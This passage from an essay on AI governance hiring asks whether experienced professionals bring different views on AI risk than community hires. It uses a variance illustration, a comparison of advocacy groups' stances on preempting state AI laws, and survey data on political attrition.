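The central claim is that experienced hires brought different beliefs about the danger of AI. A proper test would be a survey of governance researchers that recorded their earlier careers, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and when they expect very powerful systems. The 2022 survey on intermediate goals came too early to cover most of the later hiring, and the employers and critics who have argued about that hiring haven't pointed to a newer survey, so the evidence they offer doesn't test the claim.

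Such a survey would also need to report more than averages. If a staff is half community hires and half experienced hires, the variance of its estimates is

$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2$$

where each *μ* is a group's average estimate and each *σ* is its standard deviation, which measures how far its members' estimates typically lie from that average. Suppose the community hires put the chance of catastrophe at 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, while the experienced hires average 5%, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation for the whole staff is then 10.9 points, barely more than among the community hires alone, because the newcomers agree so closely with one another. If the newcomers also averaged 20% but had a standard deviation of 20 points, the figure for the whole staff would be 15.8.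 Hiring people who are more sceptical on average may therefore do less for variety than hiring people who disagree among themselves.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

Preferred remedies are easier to observe because organisations publish them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had supported the idea, but the Senate dropped it after opposition from both parties, according to Fortune (2025). Attempts to override state laws, which American lawyers call preemption, continued.

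If experienced professionals prefer different remedies from people who started their careers in the field, the groups they lead might have taken different positions. The table compares four advocacy groups. Encode AI is a rough stand-in for groups led by community hires, although it grew out of student activism rather than effective altruism.

| Group | Leadership | Position on overriding state AI laws |
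|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Secure AI | A longtime political strategist | Opposed the 2025 moratorium and a later executive order on the same issue |
| Public First Action | Two former members of Congress | Has fought preemption, but one leader would accept it alongside comprehensive federal rules |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Conservative campaigners | Supports state laws until Congress passes its own protections |
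| Encode AI | People from youth activism | Publicised a petition against preemption |

Carson made the statement about comprehensive federal rules in an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Littlejohn's *Fighting for a Better Future* gives a founder's account of the Alliance for a Better Future. Encode AI lists the petition among its press items.

The leaders' careers made no visible difference to their positions on the moratorium. Carson's position is also close to that of Littlejohn, a conservative who wanted states to act until Congress did. But the moratorium is a poor test of whether views differ, because it would have removed state rules without replacing them, and almost anyone who wants AI regulated has a reason to object to that. Questions on which supporters of regulation disagree would be more revealing. For instance, Littlejohn wanted states to restrict children's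 access to AI companions, while Humans First asked for federal approval of the most powerful models.

A group's position may also have little to do with its staff. In February 2026, Public First Action's only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given it $20 million, and funders can choose to support groups they already agree with. A group that wants to persuade Republican state legislators has another reason to defend state laws, whoever writes its briefings. The comparison also leaves out research institutes. GovAI leaves most advocacy to others, so its silence on a bill would be little evidence of what its researchers think.

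### How people with different careers can share the same views

The simplest mechanism is self-selection. A diplomat who thinks AI risk is exaggerated is unlikely to apply for a job reducing it, so the diplomats who do apply will tend to agree with the people already there. Something similar may happen with party politics. Muehlhauser's difficulty in finding right-of-centre projects suggests that few conservatives were coming forward, although he was describing grant proposals, not job applications. One forum commenter guessed that the in-person communities from which the field recruits, especially in Berkeley, had become hostile to conservatives, which would discourage them from applying.

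Employers then screen applicants, and there is good evidence that they look for concern about AI risk. The published accounts don't show them asking about party politics, and Horizon denies selecting fellows for ideology. Screening for concern about AI risk could still affect the political mix of the people hired if that concern is more common on the left.

People may also adopt their colleagues' views after they join. A former prosecutor whose colleagues expect very powerful AI within five years may come to expect it too, because she trusts their judgement or because disagreeing at every meeting is tiring. The EA Survey provides only weak evidence of this. Among people on the left, centre-left and centre who answered in both years, 62 moved into the centre-left, the largest group, and 46 moved out of it. They may have been drifting towards the most common view, but ageing or national politics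 could have produced the same result. Testing this among governance staff would require surveying the same people when they were hired and again a few years later.

Finally, dissenters may leave. In the EA Survey, 67 of the 79 people on the right or centre-right in 2022 (85%) did not reappear in 2024, compared with 75% of those on the left or centre-left. The right-of-centre group is small, and some of the missing people may have skipped the survey or used another email address. GovAI's former officials left too, but they held one-year posts, so we can't tell from their departures whether they disagreed with their colleagues. Exit interviews might show this if employers published them.
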